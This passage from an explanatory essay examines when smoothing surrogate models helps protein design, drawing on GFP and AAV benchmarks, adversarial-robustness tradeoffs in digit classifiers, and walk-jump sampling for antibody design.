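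Part of the gain may come from easier sampling. On the hard GFP task, the sampler accepted 1 per cent of proposed mutations without smoothing and 43 per cent with it. The acceptance rule depends on the size of the difference between two predictions, so dividing all predictions by a constant might also have raised the rate. Tuning the sampler's temperature for the unsmoothed surrogate would test this, but Kirjner and colleagues report a temperature comparison only for the smoothed one. But easier sampling cannot explain the whole gain. On the medium GFP task, the acceptance rate rose only from 61 to 62 per cent, yet the median score still improved. AdaLead also improved, although it is a greedy search that mainly compares predictions and should be little affected by their scale.

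On the hard GFP task, only about 1 per cent of the sequences in the graph had measurements, and the first network predicted the scores of the rest. Smoothing therefore acted mostly on predictions, including any false peaks in them. The method could succeed by removing those errors even if it also blurred some real interactions, so its gains do not show that the real brightness of GFP is smooth.

The best smoothing strength depended on the protein. Raising the strength, g, from 1 to 10 made the results worse on AAV but had little effect on GFP. Kirjner and colleagues call the choice of strength their method's biggest limitation, because a designer does not know how rugged a new protein's objective is.

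### Does the evaluator favour smooth surrogates?

The scores for these proteins come from an evaluator network, as nobody made the proteins in a laboratory for the study. The evaluator was trained on all the available measurements (56,806 for GFP and 44,156 for AAV). It has the same architecture as the surrogate, a small convolutional network with about 157,000 parameters.

The plain surrogate also has the shared architecture, so that architecture alone does not favour smoothing. However, the evaluator may be smoother than the real protein. If it misses a mutation that destroys brightness, it will give a high score to a design with that mutation, and a smoothed surrogate is likely to make the same error. Networks' preference for low-order structure makes this plausible, though a network need not miss every interaction. *On Recovering Higher-order Interactions from Protein Language Models*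 (2024) found that pairwise and three-way interactions dominated the predictions of ESM2, a large protein model, for GFP. These are predictions rather than measurements, so they do not establish how rugged GFP really is.

Kirjner and colleagues also compared the surrogates with real measurements withheld from training, a test that doesn't rely on the evaluator. On the hard tasks, smoothing reduced the average error from 1.44 to 0.93 for GFP and from 3.70 to 3.09 for AAV, even though it worsened the fit to the training data. This is good evidence that the smoothed surrogate was more accurate, at least on existing sequences.

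Smoothing stopped helping when the training data became too poor. On two harder AAV tasks, where the best sequences were at least 13 mutations away, it raised the error from 3.99 to 4.24 and from 4.13 to 4.37, and the evaluator's scores for the designs hardly changed. On the hardest GFP task, with 397 training sequences, the median score was zero with or without smoothing.

### When a model is not sensitive enough

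A surrogate that is too smooth can miss a real improvement, as in the three-site example, or a real drop. If one mutation ruins an otherwise good protein, a surrogate that assigns similar scores to similar sequences will overrate the ruined version.

The clearest measurements of this kind of error come from image classifiers. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues altered handwritten digits until people read them as a different digit, for example by changing 20 pixels to turn a 3 into a 5. On one set of successfully altered digits, an ordinary classifier gave the same label as the human readers 80 per cent of the time, while five classifiers designed to ignore small changes did so only 27 to 58 per cent of the time.

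A classifier with a mathematical guarantee of robustness can still mislabel images whose true label has changed. Tramèr and colleagues tested one that was proven to keep the correct original label on at least 87 per cent of test images, whatever changes an attacker made within a set limit. They produced 100 altered images within that limit. The classifier gave 96 of them the original label, but agreed with people on only 63. On 50 images that one of the researchers altered by hand, it agreed with people 12 per cent of the time. The proof was correct, but it relied on the assumption that no change within the limit could alter the true label.

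Distance is a poor guide to which changes matter. Suppose one mutation ruins a protein while five others together have no effect. A surrogate whose predictions stay constant across any change of up to five mutations will miss the ruinous one, but without that constraint it may give false importance to the five harmless ones. No single radius can prevent both errors. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance that always matches the true labels is as hard as solving the classification task, because a classifier could then copy the label of the nearest example.

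Knowing which changes are harmless helps more than a general limit on distance. Tramèr and colleagues trained classifiers on digits that were rotated and shifted slightly, which doesn't change what digit they are, and these classifiers agreed with people more often. Classifiers trained to withstand large pixel changes still did worse than an ordinary one. The experiments used only digits, and the researchers deliberately searched for failures, so the percentages do not transfer to design. The argument about distance still applies there, because a step of a given size can matter greatly in one direction and not at all in another.

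### Smoothed energy models for antibodies

*Protein Discovery with Discrete Walk-Jump Sampling* (Frey, Berenberg and colleagues, 2023) reports laboratory tests of a related kind of smoothing. The model learns what working antibodies look like and generates more of them, rather than predicting a score. An energy function assigns low values to sequences that resemble the training data, and the search moves towards low energy.

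Valid antibody sequences are isolated points in an enormous space, so an energy function fitted directly to them is hard to search. Frey and colleagues add random noise to the numbers that encode each sequence and fit the energy function to the noisy versions. With enough noise, the regions around different sequences overlap, so a search can move between them. Their rule of thumb, based on the largest distance between any two sequences, puts the smallest sufficient noise at a standard deviation of about 0.5, which agrees with what worked best in practice.

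The search takes place entirely among noisy sequences. A second network then removes the noise, estimating the original sequence x from a noisy point y by

x̂ = y + σ² ∇ log p(y)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and p the density of noisy sequences. The gradient points towards where real sequences are common. Taking the most likely amino acid at each site then gives a definite sequence, so the final design is not a blurred average.

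Of 277 antibodies designed this way, 270 (97 per cent) could be produced and purified in the laboratory, compared with 42 per cent of those designed with an energy model trained on clean data. This is strong evidence for the complete method, but the two methods differed in both smoothing and noise removal, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of smoothing. The result also matters for a rugged objective, because Frey and colleagues confirmed that fewer than four badly chosen changes can prevent an antibody from being produced.

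In another test, they redesigned part of trastuzumab, an antibody that binds to the cancer-related protein HER2. They trained the model only on variants known to bind, and 70 per cent of the new designs they tested bound to HER2. The reported rates for two other generative methods on the same task were 25 and 22 per cent, and filtering raised the second to 57 per cent. The test had no unsmoothed version for comparison, and its goal was to produce more sequences like the known binders, which is easier than finding one better than all of them. The result therefore does not show that smoothing finds the highest peak of a rugged objective.

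### When smoothing helps anyway

Smoothing is most useful when the apparent ruggedness is measurement noise. For example, experimenters measured the natural form of GFP several times, and some of the results fell in the 50th to 60th percentile of the data, even though that sequence is among the brightest. Kirjner and colleagues point out that this puts a top sequence into the training data of the Design-Bench version of the task. A surrogate that fits every such measurement exactly will learn differences that do not exist.

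Random noise spreads evenly over all possible interactions, most of which involve many sites. With 13 two-option sites, only 92 of the 8,192 coefficients involve two sites or fewer. If every sequence is measured once with independent noise, smoothing with g = 1 reduces the noise's standard deviation to about 8 per cent of its original value. Single-site effects keep 33 per cent of their size and three-way interactions 14 per cent, so both become easier to detect. Only interactions among six or more sites become harder to detect. Smoothing can therefore improve the choice of design when the data are noisy, even though the same smoothing led to the wrong design with perfect data.

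Repeated measurements help a designer tell whether a difference between two similar designs is real. If their measured values differ by much more than repeated measurements of the same design do, the difference is probably real and the surrogate should keep it. If they differ by about as much, smoothing out the difference does little harm.

Smoothing can also guide a search on a truly rugged objective, provided that the designer makes the final choice using an unsmoothed score or measurement. In the three-site example, 000 and 111 both remain local maxima after smoothing. A designer who makes only the top-ranked design gets 0.9, but one who makes and measures both finds the true best. The designer could choose with the unsmoothed surrogate instead, which requires no new measurements, but unlike a laboratory measurement, it may bring back the false peaks that smoothing was meant to remove.

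Some drug designers divide the work in a similar way. *Predicting Activity Cliffs for Autonomous Medicinal Chemistry* (2026) found that a model can predict where on a molecule a small change is likely to have a large effect, but not which change to make. It uses the prediction to choose 6 to 9 molecules for a first round of experiments, instead of the usual 20 to 40, and uses the experimental results to choose between specific changes.
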